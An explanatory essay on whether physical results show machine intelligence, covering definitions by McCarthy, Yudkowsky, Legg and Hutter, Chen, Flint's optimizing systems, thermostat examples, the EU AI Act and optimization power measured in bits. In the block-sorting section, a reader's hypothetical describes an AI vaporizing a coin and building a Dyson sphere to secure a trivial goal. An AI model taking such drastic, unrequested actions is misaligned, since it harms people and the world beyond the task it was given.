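# Physical influence as a measure of machine intelligence

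## The claim that physical results show intelligence

Comparing the intelligence of machines, people and animals requires a property that they can all have. One candidate is physical influence, the difference a system makes to the physical world. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a machine is intelligent if it can reliably bring about goals in the physical world, whatever goes on inside it. Critics reply that good results can also come from strong motors, luck or a clever designer, and that intelligence depends on how a system gets its results.

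In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, listed eight criteria for a good definition of intelligence. The last uses physical achievements to test a definition. It should give a very high rating to an entity that can build its own Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around a star, but not to anything that could not build a wooden wagon "even if it wanted to, and had hands".

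With those last words, Yudkowsky allows for two reasons why something might not build wagons. It may not want one, or it may have nothing to build with, and neither counts against it. Failure counts against it only if it wants a wagon and has the means to build one. The criterion is therefore about ability, and a system with no record of having done anything could still meet it.

The other criteria explain why Yudkowsky focuses on deeds. A definition of intelligence should separate function from form. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing this doesn't help someone design an aeroplane. The definition should also not be tied to humans, in the way that a flying test standardised on the average pigeon would be tied to pigeons. Finally, it should let an observer recognise intelligence from outside, without assuming what the system's goals are.

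### From goals in the world to prediction and steering

The idea is older than Yudkowsky's list. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, said in the *Oral History of John McCarthy* (Computer History Museum, 2012) that we relate intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. His *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) gives the definition that later writers quote most, that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

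McCarthy's definition counts only the computational part of an ability as intelligence. A crane and its driver can lift a steel beam, but the crane's strength belongs to the non-computational part of that ability. On this definition, intelligence is one component of what produces results. McCarthy also rejected a yes-or-no view of intelligence. He held that it involves many mechanisms, that researchers have put only some of them into computers, and that a program that performs impressively with the few it has is "somewhat intelligent". A textbook section with the same title, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, defines the field in terms of agents that act intelligently and treats thought as important because it affects action.

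*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Three features recur in them: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combine these in their own informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because Legg and Hutter regard both as implicit, since both help an agent succeed widely. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the definition into a formula. The claim about physical results is narrower than this definition because it covers only physical environments, but looser because it does not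 require a wide range of them.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the terms in these definitions. The agent is the system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, in this case the robot with its sensors and program. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect, such as the carpet, the chair legs and the cat. Actuators are the parts through which the agent changes the environment, here the wheels, brush and fan. The goal is a floor without dust. The robot has physical influence when it knocks over a vase, but it is steering only when its influence moves the world towards the goal, as when it picks up dust. The baseline is what would have happened without the robot. If somebody sweeps the house every evening anyway, the robot makes little difference to how clean the floor is at midnight.

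"Goal" is the most problematic of these terms. In discussing McCarthy's definition, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), asked whether a vacuum cleaner really has a goal. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton – The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton answered with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that having a goal is a relation between a system and an observer. A system seeks a goal if thinking about its outcomes is more useful to the observer than thinking about its mechanisms. A vacuum cleaner's owner does best to think of it as cleaning the floor, but a technician fixing a jammed brush needs to think about belts and motors.

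That makes goals fairly easy to attribute, and an observer could use them to credit anything with success. Yudkowsky guards against this by treating complicated goals as improbable from the start, so an observer should not conclude that a lottery machine's goal was to produce the six numbers it drew.

The fullest recent account is *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in its wheel have almost nothing in common inside, so a list of parts can't define an engine. Each is an engine because it turns some other form of energy into motion. The supplement likewise defines intelligence by the work it does, which is predicting what will happen and steering towards some outcomes over others. A stock market,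 a chess program and a brain each do some of this work, though they share no inner design.

An observer can grade predictions by a single standard, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the truth. Suppose a forecaster thinks the sky outside is blue with a probability of 80 percent and grey with a probability of 20 percent. If the reward is the probability itself, an honest report earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average (the supplement prints 0.64, which omits the second term). A false report of 100 percent blue earns 0.8, so this rule encourages overconfidence. If the reward is the logarithm, reporting a probability *q* of blue earns 0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log (1 − *q*) on average, which is highest at the honest report, *q* = 0.8. Other rules also encourage honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether one scores "blue and dry" as one question or two.

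Two weather forecasters with the same starting information will tend to agree more as each gets better, because their forecasts are checked against the same weather. Goals do not converge in this way. Opposing generals can be equally skilled and want opposite things. If Alice hates pineapple on pizza and Bob loves it, the arrival of a pineapple pizza is a failure of steering for Alice and a success for Bob. The supplement supports the distinction with the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem. Roughly, the theorem implies that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function that ranks outcomes. Evidence can correct the probabilities but not the ranking.

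A physical result alone doesn't show how well a person or machine steered, meaning how well they brought about the outcome they wanted. A pizza on the table looks the same whether or not anyone wanted pizza, so an observer first needs some idea of the intended outcome. Testing prediction instead doesn't remove the need to consider steering, because in practice good prediction requires it too. A physicist who wants better forecasts has to plan an experiment, and has to find stronger magnets if the first ones are too weak.

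### Three claims and two readings

People who say that physical results show intelligence may mean any of three things. They may mean that results are sufficient, so anything that reliably achieves goals in the physical world is intelligent. They may mean that results are necessary, so nothing is intelligent without them. Or they may mean that the size of the results measures the amount of intelligence.

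The claim that physical results are enough to show intelligence is independent of the claim that intelligence requires them. McCarthy made a similar point about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation. He thought a machine that passes should count as intelligent, but that a machine could be intelligent and still know too little about people to imitate one. Likewise, a person can accept that building a Dyson sphere would show intelligence and still think a mathematician who never builds anything is highly intelligent.

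Yudkowsky's criterion mixes all three. The half about the Dyson sphere is a sufficiency claim, and the half about the wagon is a necessity claim, though a weak one, because it concerns only very high ratings and assumes that the mind wants to make a wagon and has hands. The jump in scale from wagon to star suggests a measure, but Yudkowsky is the most cautious of all about measurement. Yudkowsky's proposed measure, optimization power, expresses in bits how unlikely an outcome at least as good would be by chance, and Yudkowsky conceded in the 2008 essay that nobody can compute it exactly for a real-world problem. Pressed by the economist Robin Hanson on how to account for the resources a mind uses, Yudkowsky allowed that a partial ordering of intelligences might be the best available. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, in Facing the Intelligence Explosion, also objects that a gift of ten billion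 dollars would raise a person's ability to achieve goals without changing their intelligence.

The sufficiency claim has two readings. On the evidence reading, results are a sign of intelligence, as a fever is a sign of infection. The sign may be very reliable, but a doctor who finds another cause for the fever withdraws the diagnosis. On the constitution reading, intelligence consists in getting such results, as being an engine consists in turning energy into motion. Nobody could show that a working engine was not an engine by examining its parts.

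McCarthy's definition fits the evidence reading better, since the computational part is only one of the things that produce a result. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is close to the constitution reading, since it counts any device that does the work of intelligence as intelligent. It adds that words are just words and other people may define this one differently. If the definition is only a stipulation, no machine's behavior can prove it wrong, and a critic can show at most that it groups unlike things together. The evidence reading leaves more to test, because anyone who infers intelligence from a clean floor or a finished wagon will expect the same system to cope with other things, and that expectation can turn out to be wrong.

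### The argument in premises

Neither McCarthy nor Yudkowsky argues step by step that physical results are enough to show intelligence. Reconstructed in terms of prediction and steering, the argument might run as follows.

1. The system regularly brings some part of the physical world into a goal state, from varied starting points and despite disturbances.
2. Without the system, that state would have been unlikely.
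3. The system itself does the work, rather than its designers, its helpers or the resources at its disposal.
4. A system can do all this only if it predicts, in some form, what its actions will lead to and selects its actions accordingly.
5. Whatever predicts and selects in this way is intelligent, regardless of its material and inner design.

Therefore the system is intelligent.

The first three premises are factual claims about a particular machine. A robot vacuum cleaner in a house where nobody sweeps probably satisfies premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is open to dispute because engineers chose the vacuum cleaner's sensors and wrote its routines.

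Premises 4 and 5 are both general claims, and it is hard to defend both with the same meaning of "predicts". A very cheap cleaning robot might drive straight ahead until it hits something, turn by a random angle and drive on. Given enough time, it will clean most of a room without forecasting anything. A defender can save premise 4 by reading "in some form" so broadly that the turn after a bump counts as an implicit prediction that the way ahead is blocked. Premise 5 then implies that the robot is at least slightly intelligent, which many people will reject. If the defender narrows "predicts" to make premise 5 plausible, premise 4 becomes false.

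On the constitution reading, premise 4 drops out and premise 5 simply states that whatever satisfies the first three is intelligent. One clear case of steady, self-made success without intelligence would refute that premise. On the evidence reading, "only if" becomes "usually only if", so a critic has to show that such cases are common, either in general or among machines of the kind in question.

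Legg and Hutter would object instead that premise 1 mentions a single goal state, because their definition requires success across a wide range of environments. A defender could add that requirement to premise 1, but fewer machines would meet the stricter condition.

### Prediction and benefit as a rival definition

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), by Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo, challenges the claim most directly. Chen wants a definition that allows fair comparison between people and AI systems, and borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that when scientists replace an everyday concept with an exact one, they should judge the new concept by its similarity to the everyday one, its exactness, its fruitfulness for science, and its simplicity, because it makes little sense to ask whether it is correct. Defining intelligence as the time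 someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but useless because it is too far from the everyday concept. Chen applies the four tests to six kinds of definition.

| Intelligence as | Main objections in Chen |
|---|---|
| IQ test scores | Excludes infants, animals and anyone who cannot sit the test; developers can build a system for the test alone |
| Solving complex problems | "Complex" has no exact meaning; success depends on motor skill |
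| Maximising reward | A good outcome may come about without foresight; people and machines share no common scale of reward |
| Adapting to environments | Covers viruses and tardigrades; neglects planning for the future |
| Learning efficiently | Children often learn faster than adults, so intelligence would decline with age |
| Predicting | Covers weather forecasting systems; leaves out what a system does with its forecasts |

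Two of the objections bear directly on physical results. The first is a thought experiment about a person inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision. The person does better at almost every task but is no more intelligent than before. This is a good argument against the claim that physical results measure intelligence, but it does little against the claim that they are sufficient to show it, because the robot has an intelligent person inside. Yudkowsky's condition about hands suggests the obvious remedy, which is to compare systems with equal actuators. Chen similarly recommends tests in simulated worlds that give every subject the same motor skills.

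The second objection concerns the marshmallow experiment, in which children who wait get more sweets. A child who ends up with more may have foreseen the gain, or may have wanted the sweets at once and waited by accident. An observer can't tell which from the outcome alone. This is a problem for premise 4, though mainly when someone judges by a single result. Chen grants that repeated success is better evidence, and compares it to the way people trust an investment adviser who earns steady returns.

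Chen proposes that intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Prediction alone is not enough because it leaves out action. If two people foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, they would still be equally intelligent under a definition based only on prediction. Chen calls the ability to benefit from a prediction "gainability". It consists of thinking of available actions and judging how good the resulting states would be.

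Chen's account resembles prediction plus steering, since both combine a forecast with its use, and Chen allows the benefit to go to someone else, such as the subject's family. The accounts differ in how they link the forecast to its use. Chen requires the benefit to come from the subject's own prediction, so a system that reaches its goal any other way is not intelligent on this account, however good the result. Chen therefore says that successful adaptation is more a result of intelligence than its definition, which amounts to treating physical results as evidence of intelligence.

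The disagreement is sharpest over very simple creatures. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defines intelligence in a 2025 book from Antikythera as the ability to "model, predict, and influence one's future", and accepts that every living organism is therefore intelligent to some degree. Chen considers it a reason to reject a definition if it counts bacteria as intelligent. The two could agree on everything a bacterium does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, so no experiment on bacteria will decide between them.

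Chen's definition requires accurate prediction, yet Chen also says that a subject with poor accuracy may still be highly intelligent if it thinks of enough possible actions. Chen concludes that the AI agents now in commercial use are not intelligent because they lack gainability and "spontaneous" prediction, meaning forecasts that no outside stimulus triggers. Chen supports this conclusion only with argument, describing a suitable test but reporting no scores from it. In the test, a laundry robot and a person both say when the washing should go out and come in, and the examiner then checks how wet the clothes are.

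Pei Wang, another AI researcher, gives results even less weight. Wang observes in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that computers already solve many problems better than any human, yet people still feel that something is missing. Wang's definition therefore depends on whether a system's behaviour changes as it gains experience, not on how capable that behaviour is. In a 2018 survey of experts that Chen cites, 56 percent of respondents agreed with a definition of Wang's, the highest share for any of the nine definitions offered. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) replied in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, because people use success to judge whether an animal or a human expert is intelligent.

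## Steady results without thought in a thermostat and a rolling ball

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C all winter, and a ball released anywhere on the sides of a valley ends up at the bottom. Both produce steady physical results, but hardly anyone would call either intelligent, so they are good tests of the claim that such results are enough to show intelligence. They bear first on the claim's opening premise, that a system regularly brings some part of the world into a goal state from varied starting points and despite disturbances.

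### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

In 2020 Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, stated something close to that premise precisely. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of states, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if it is disturbed on the way. The system's configuration space is the set of all states it could be in, and a perturbation is any change made to the system while it is running.

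One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by adjusting a guess *x* to make (*x*² − 2)² smaller. With a step size of 0.05, a guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.33, then 1.39, and approaches 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the next steps correct it, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, so Flint overstates the case in saying that any starting guess will do, but the range of starting guesses that lead to the target is still far larger than the target itself.

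Flint defines the system to include both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. A team of builders, sealed in a chamber with materials, food and a blueprint, forms one system with the house. If a visitor knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day. Flint does not count billiard balls or a satellite as optimizing systems. The balls eventually come to rest, but nudging one while it is moving changes where they stop, and a satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit.

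Now take a ball in a smooth valley 20 metres across, with its lowest point in the middle. The configuration space contains every position and speed the ball could have. The target set is a single state, with the ball at rest at the lowest point. The basin covers every starting position up to the rims, as long as the ball isn't moving fast enough to leave the valley. If someone pushes the ball two metres up the slope, it rolls down again. So the ball and valley qualify, as Flint accepts. But a ball placed beyond the rim rolls somewhere else, and a cube placed on the slope may not roll at all.

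Suppose the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to have the ball at the bottom. Usually it has nothing to do, because gravity brings the ball there anyway. The robot makes a difference when someone builds a low wall across one slope, four metres from the bottom. Without the robot, every ball released from rest on the six metres above the wall ends up against it, so that strip is no longer part of the basin. The robot restores the strip to the basin by lifting the ball over the wall. Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, with the ball at the weak end and a capable robot much further along.

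Philosophers of biology say a system shows persistence if it keeps reaching an end state despite disturbances, and plasticity if it can get there by different routes. The ball has some persistence, but its only route is downhill. A test with a single wall gives weak evidence of plasticity even for the robot, because a machine that lifted every stationary ball a metre towards the middle would pass without detecting the wall. Tests with a variety of unfamiliar obstacles would give stronger evidence, which is why researchers perturb real robots in many different ways.

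### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems on three scales. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how strong they can be, before it stops moving toward its target. Duality is how far the system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target without making it less effective. Flint discusses the ball, the tree and the robot at length but mentions heat regulators only in passing, so the thermostat's entries in this table are inferred from the definitions, as is the ball's duality.

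| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Recovers from pushes, but not from a wall or a change of shape | Low: ball, slope and gravity act together | Low: a new resting place requires a new valley |
| Tree | Very high: can regrow from a stump | Low: no separate part does the growing | Middling: a new leaf shape requires new DNA in all the cells at once |
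| Thermostat with heater | Recovers from draughts and changes of weather, within limits | High: the device warms the room | High, but only among temperatures |
| Robot moving a ball | Copes with many changes to the ball and valley, but few to itself | High: the robot moves the ball | High: a few memory cells hold the goal |

None of these scales ranks the four by intelligence. The tree is the most robust, and Flint remarks that no machine of the time could gather resources so flexibly or recover from such injuries. The robot is fragile by comparison, because one wrong bit in its memory can disable it, or reverse a sign so that it carries the ball to the highest point. The thermostat scores well on retargetability, since a small turn of the dial gives it a new target. Retargetability looks more promising than robustness because a system that can take on any new goal must have some general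 means of reaching goals, but the thermostat pursues every target with the same switch.

### A thermostat in numbers

A room has a 2-kilowatt heater and loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. The thermostat switches the heater on below 20 °C and off above it. When it is 10 °C outside, keeping the room at 20 °C takes 100 × (20 − 10) = 1,000 watts on average, so the heater runs half the time. At 0 °C it takes 2,000 watts, and the heater runs constantly. At −5 °C it would take 2,500 watts, which the heater can't supply, so the room settles at 15 °C. The basin therefore has an edge at an outside temperature of 0 °C. It has another at 20 °C because the heater can't cool the room, which drifts up to 30 °C on a 30 °C day.

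The room recovers more slowly when the outside temperature is near the cold edge of the basin. Suppose a million joules warm the room and its contents by one degree, and someone airs the room until it falls to 15 °C and then shuts the window. With the heater on and an outside temperature of *E*, the room's temperature *T* rises by (2,000 − 100 (*T* − *E*)) / 1,000,000 degrees per second. The room returns to 20 °C after 68 minutes if it is 10 °C outside, but takes three and a half hours if it is 2 °C. At exactly 0 °C, the room approaches 20 °C but never reaches it. If the window stays open and the heat loss triples, the heater can keep the room only 6.7 degrees warmer than outside, so the edge of the basin rises from 0 °C to 13.3 °C.

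If its sensor reads three degrees too low, a thermostat set to 20 °C holds the room at 23 °C just as steadily. One commenter on Flint's essay noted that agents are generally easier to retarget through their sensors than through their actuators, since a weaker heater would only make the same target harder to reach.

The thermostat and heater satisfy the first premise of the argument for intelligence within these limits. They also satisfy the second, because the room would be much colder in winter without them, and arguably the third, though an engineer chose the rule. The fourth premise, which requires prediction, raises the same problem as it does for the cleaning robot that turns whenever it bumps into something. The thermostat only compares two temperatures. Either this comparison counts as an implicit prediction, and the thermostat is slightly intelligent, or the premise is false.

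### Bottle caps, livers and metal bars

Under another definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* gives two counterexamples, one of which is a bottle cap. A screwed-on cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than a loose cap or none, but it is only a rigid object, and its designer did the optimizing. Filan, who credits this example largely to Abram Demski, concedes that it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's definition, since "rigid object" is a simpler description of a cap than "optimizer".

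The second counterexample, a liver, is harder to dismiss. It seems wrong to say that a liver is optimizing its owner's bank balance, yet the liver is complicated, and without it the owner would die and stop earning money. Given how the rest of the body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise the balance much further.

Flint's definition excludes the capped bottle because the water starts and stays inside. The basin is no larger than the target set, and the cap does nothing to bring back a molecule that gets out. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver does the optimizing when a person earns money. In Flint's view, the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and the liver is a part the system needs, so the question is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver plainly does optimize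 something, such as the body's internal balance, and that the point was only that it doesn't optimize income.

People who infer intelligence from physical results can't avoid the question as Flint does, because in their third premise they credit one particular machine. The second premise has a separate problem. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility to find optimizers whose absence would change nothing. One example would be a room with a spare thermostat and heater that start up only if the main ones fail. The main pair does all the heating, yet the room would be just as warm without it.

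Many readers welcomed Flint's definition, but some thought it was too broad. One reviewer pointed out, as Flint had acknowledged, that mathematicians already have the concept of an attractor, a set of states that a system tends towards from many starting points. The reviewer argued that the clause about perturbations adds nothing to this, since a system disturbed within its basin (the set of those starting points) is still in its basin. The reviewer wanted the definition to require learning as well, meaning that an agent can steer towards its goal in many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that requirement, the definition puts pandemics and runaway global warming in the same class as dangerous AI, although they need different remedies.

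Even a cooling metal bar passes the test, because its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern, and does so again if someone holds a match to one end. The commenter who raised this case added that the bar seems more robust than an AI agent, because it is unaffected by losing a sliver of metal, while an agent could stop working if its computer lost a sliver. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, accepts that attractors are optimizers but describes agents as the more interesting kind. It also reports that no formal definition has been accepted, and still lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases.

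Whether a system passes Flint's test also depends on how an observer describes its states. A satellite in a low orbit fails if the target is its original orbit, but passes if the target is a burnt wreck on the ground, because drag will bring it down from a wide range of orbits. Another commenter imagined a bottle whose cap lets water molecules in but not out, so that in a sealed room it would slowly collect all the water. The bottle fails if the basin contains only states with the water already inside, and passes if the basin includes the rest of the room, although it behaves the same way under both descriptions. The commenter proposed requiring a basin larger than the target and then judging the bottle by its behaviour, which rules out an ordinary cap and admits the one-way cap.

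That remedy doesn't help with a program that repeatedly sets a number in a computer's memory to zero. If the number has 64 binary digits, the program takes about 18 billion billion starting states to a single target, and adding digits can make the ratio arbitrarily large. The relative size of basin and target is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a result was to achieve. Yudkowsky's method of scoring outcomes by their improbability also requires choosing how to describe the possible outcomes.

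At the finest level of description, hardly anything qualifies, because a closed physical system doesn't move from a larger set of exact microscopic states into a smaller one. When the ball stops, friction has warmed the ground, and the ground's atoms can then be in more arrangements than before. The target set is small only if one describes the valley by something people care about, such as the ball's position.

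### When a system has a goal

If the observer's description helps to decide what the target is, calling that target the system's goal needs justification. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to justify talk of goals from behaviour alone, without looking inside the object. They first distinguish active behaviour, in which the object is the source of the energy, from passive behaviour, like that of a thrown stone. A rolling ball is most naturally classed as passive, since its energy comes from whatever carried it up the slope.

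Active behaviour is purposeful, on their account, if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition. A clock doesn't, because its orderly movement has no such end point, and neither does a roulette wheel, because its makers wanted it to have no purpose. Purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. Feedback doesn't guarantee success. A machine that chases a light may overcorrect when it overshoots, swing wider each time and miss altogether.

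The thermostat fits this account well, and machines of its kind are much older than the theory. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1624 report that Cornelis Drebbel's furnace kept a fire at any heat its user wanted. It also quotes Rosenblueth and Wiener, who in 1950 described a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or a set of mechanical sensors and controls is steering.

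Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that purposeful behaviour may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone. A thermostat, like the amoeba, makes no predictions. Their classification therefore allows a system to pursue a goal without predicting anything, which the fourth premise rules out.

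Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" was vague. Daniel Dennett made interpretation central. Someone who takes his intentional stance towards a thing treats it as having beliefs and goals, and expects it to do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. The stance is appropriate when it is the best way to predict the thing's behaviour. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), Rich Sutton applies this to the thermostat, which its user sees as trying to maintain a temperature.

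This standard separates the ball from the robot. Someone who thinks the ball wants to reach the bottom will wrongly expect it to find a way round the wall. They could predict its path better from gravity and friction. An observer who knows the robot's goal can predict that it will get past the wall, even with no idea how. The thermostat falls in between. Someone who thinks it wants 20 °C will correctly predict that the heater will come on in the evening, but if they take that idea very seriously, they will also wrongly expect the thermostat to do something about the open window.

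Filan rejects this kind of definition because it breaks down for someone who has an algorithm's source code and can compute what it will do. Filan wants to find out whether a program optimizes before anyone runs it, and so prefers a definition based on the program's internal workings. In a later review, Filan still held that agency is a mechanical fact about a system, but knew of no definition that captured it. A follower of Dennett could answer that a computation doesn't help anyone predict anything if nobody has time to carry it out. That answer is fair for a resident in a cold house, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how a machine will behave in a setting where nobody has watched it, because a goal that fits the machine's past behaviour doesn't explain why it should keep fitting.

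### Influence and inference in European law

The European Union's AI Act needs a definition that settles similar cases, because it applies only to AI systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and has explicit or implicit objectives. The system also infers from its input what to put out, which may be a forecast, a piece of text, a suggestion or a decision, and this output "can influence physical or virtual environments".

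The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give physical influence a modest role. They use it to show that AI systems are not passive, with a robot arm as the example. They also say that an observer may deduce a system's implicit objectives from its behaviour, much as Sutton would. A thermostat with a heater has both physical influence and an objective in this sense, but it lacks inference, which the guidelines call a "key, indispensable condition". The guidelines don't mention thermostats, but they exclude any system that runs only on fixed rules written by people, and "on below 20 °C, off above it" is such a rule.

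The guidelines also exclude some programs that make forecasts, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, because it performs no better than a basic statistical rule. They exclude a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a preset formula, yet include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human experts have encoded. The difference between following rules and drawing conclusions from them is hard to see in some of these examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In the accompanying announcement, *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the European Commission promised to update the guidelines as new cases arise.

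Some systems do qualify, such as those that use machine learning to estimate energy consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and people's habits. A thermostat that used such a model to decide when to start heating would probably qualify too, even if a fixed-rule thermostat kept its room just as close to 20 °C.

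## Counting the influence of a block-sorting robot in bits

Flint's scales describe how well a system holds to its target, but they give no figure for how unlikely the result would have been without it. Yudkowsky's optimization power supplies one. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) builds it from a list of possible outcomes and an order of preference among them. The observer counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes minus the base-two logarithm:

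optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

The score is in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. An outcome in the best half scores 1 bit, and one in the best quarter scores 2. In *Optimization*, an essay from earlier the same year, Yudkowsky puts a one-in-a-million target at 20 bits. Because bits are a logarithmic scale, the numbers stay manageable even for very unlikely outcomes. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

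A robot arm puts ten labelled blocks into ten labelled bins, one to a bin. The first bin can hold any of ten blocks, the second any of the remaining nine, and so on, which makes 3,628,800 possible arrangements. Only one is perfect, so a perfect sort scores log₂ 3,628,800, or 21.8 bits. If the arm's owner ranks the other arrangements by how many swaps of two blocks are needed to correct them, the next best are those one swap from perfect. There are 45 of these, because ten blocks make 45 pairs. Including the perfect arrangement, 46 are at least that good, so an arrangement one swap from perfect scores log₂ (3,628,800/46), or 16.3 bits.

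| Swaps from perfect | Arrangements at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21.8 |
| 1 | 46 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 916 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 10,366 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 342,964 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 2,239,344 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 0 |

An arm that set the blocks down at random would still average about 1 bit, because some of its trays would be fairly well sorted by luck and none can score below zero. A score of one or two bits could therefore easily be luck. A score of 21.8 bits quantifies the second premise of the argument for intelligence, that the goal state would have been unlikely without the system.

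### The list of outcomes

There are 3,628,800 possible outcomes only if each bin holds one block. If blocks could share bins, each of the ten blocks could land in any of the ten bins, giving ten billion possible outcomes. The same perfectly sorted tray would then score 33.2 bits.

Extra detail affects the score only if the goal depends on it. A cube can sit in its bin in 24 ways. If the owner doesn't mind how the cubes sit, counting these orientations multiplies the number of good outcomes and the total number of outcomes by the same factor, so the score stays at 21.8 bits. If every label has to face up and be the right way round, a perfect tray scores 67.6 bits.

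Yudkowsky uses the same point to reconcile the measure with physics, where total disorder never falls. Moving a switch from an unknown position to the right one removes one bit of disorder from the switch but must add at least one bit elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. As with the heat from the ball in the valley, nobody minds where the photon goes.

Counting every physical state gives absurd results. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Optimization*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's earlier essay, pointed out that refrigerators and oil refineries would then be powerful optimizers. Freezing an 18-gram ice cube reduces the disorder of its molecules by about two trillion trillion bits, compared with 21.8 bits for sorting the tray.

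The goal and the list together also limit how high the score can go. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined an AI whose only goal is that a coin not come up heads on its next flip. It can score only about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a Dyson sphere to power its checks that the coin is gone. By Yudkowsky's own criterion, a machine that can build a Dyson sphere deserves a very high rating. The score is low because the goal was easy to reach by chance, so it is a poor measure of what the machine could do with a harder goal.

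### The order of preference

The same tray can score differently under another ranking. Suppose three blocks have each moved into the next one's bin. Two swaps would return them to their own bins, so the tray scores 12.0 bits in the table. If the owner ranks trays by the number of blocks in the right bin, the same tray scores 13.6 bits, because only 286 arrangements have seven or more blocks in place. If the owner wanted the blocks in reverse order, a tray in label order would be five swaps off and score 3.4 bits.

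Any jumbled tray is a perfect result for an arm whose goal was that exact jumble. Yudkowsky's presumption against complicated goals, which ruled out the lottery machine's goal, can also be expressed in bits. "In label order" is a short description, but specifying one particular jumble takes about 21.8 bits, as many as the observer would save by using that goal to predict the tray. If a hundred trays come out in the same jumble, however, the observer needs to describe it only once and saves about 21.8 bits on every tray.

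A short description of the goal isn't enough if a simpler explanation would suffice, as "rigid object" did for the bottle cap. An arm that always sorts the blocks into label order, starting from a different jumble each time, passes this test too, because an observer can predict the final order without knowing the moves.

### The baseline

The calculation so far assumes that every arrangement is equally likely without the arm. Suppose instead that a feeder already delivers the blocks in perfect order nine times in ten. The chance of a perfect tray without the arm is then 0.9, so a perfect tray scores −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. An observer who saw only the finished tray could not tell whether the arm's influence was 21.8 bits or 0.15 bits.

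Yudkowsky had allowed for outcomes with unequal probabilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, LessWrong, 2023) makes those probabilities part of the definition. The score is minus the logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. The default is what the observer expects if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. This definition also works when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

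The measure still can't register harm. Suppose the feeder delivers the blocks perfectly sorted and the arm swaps two of them. The chance of a result at least this good without the arm is about 0.9, so the arm scores 0.15 bits even though it made the arrangement worse.

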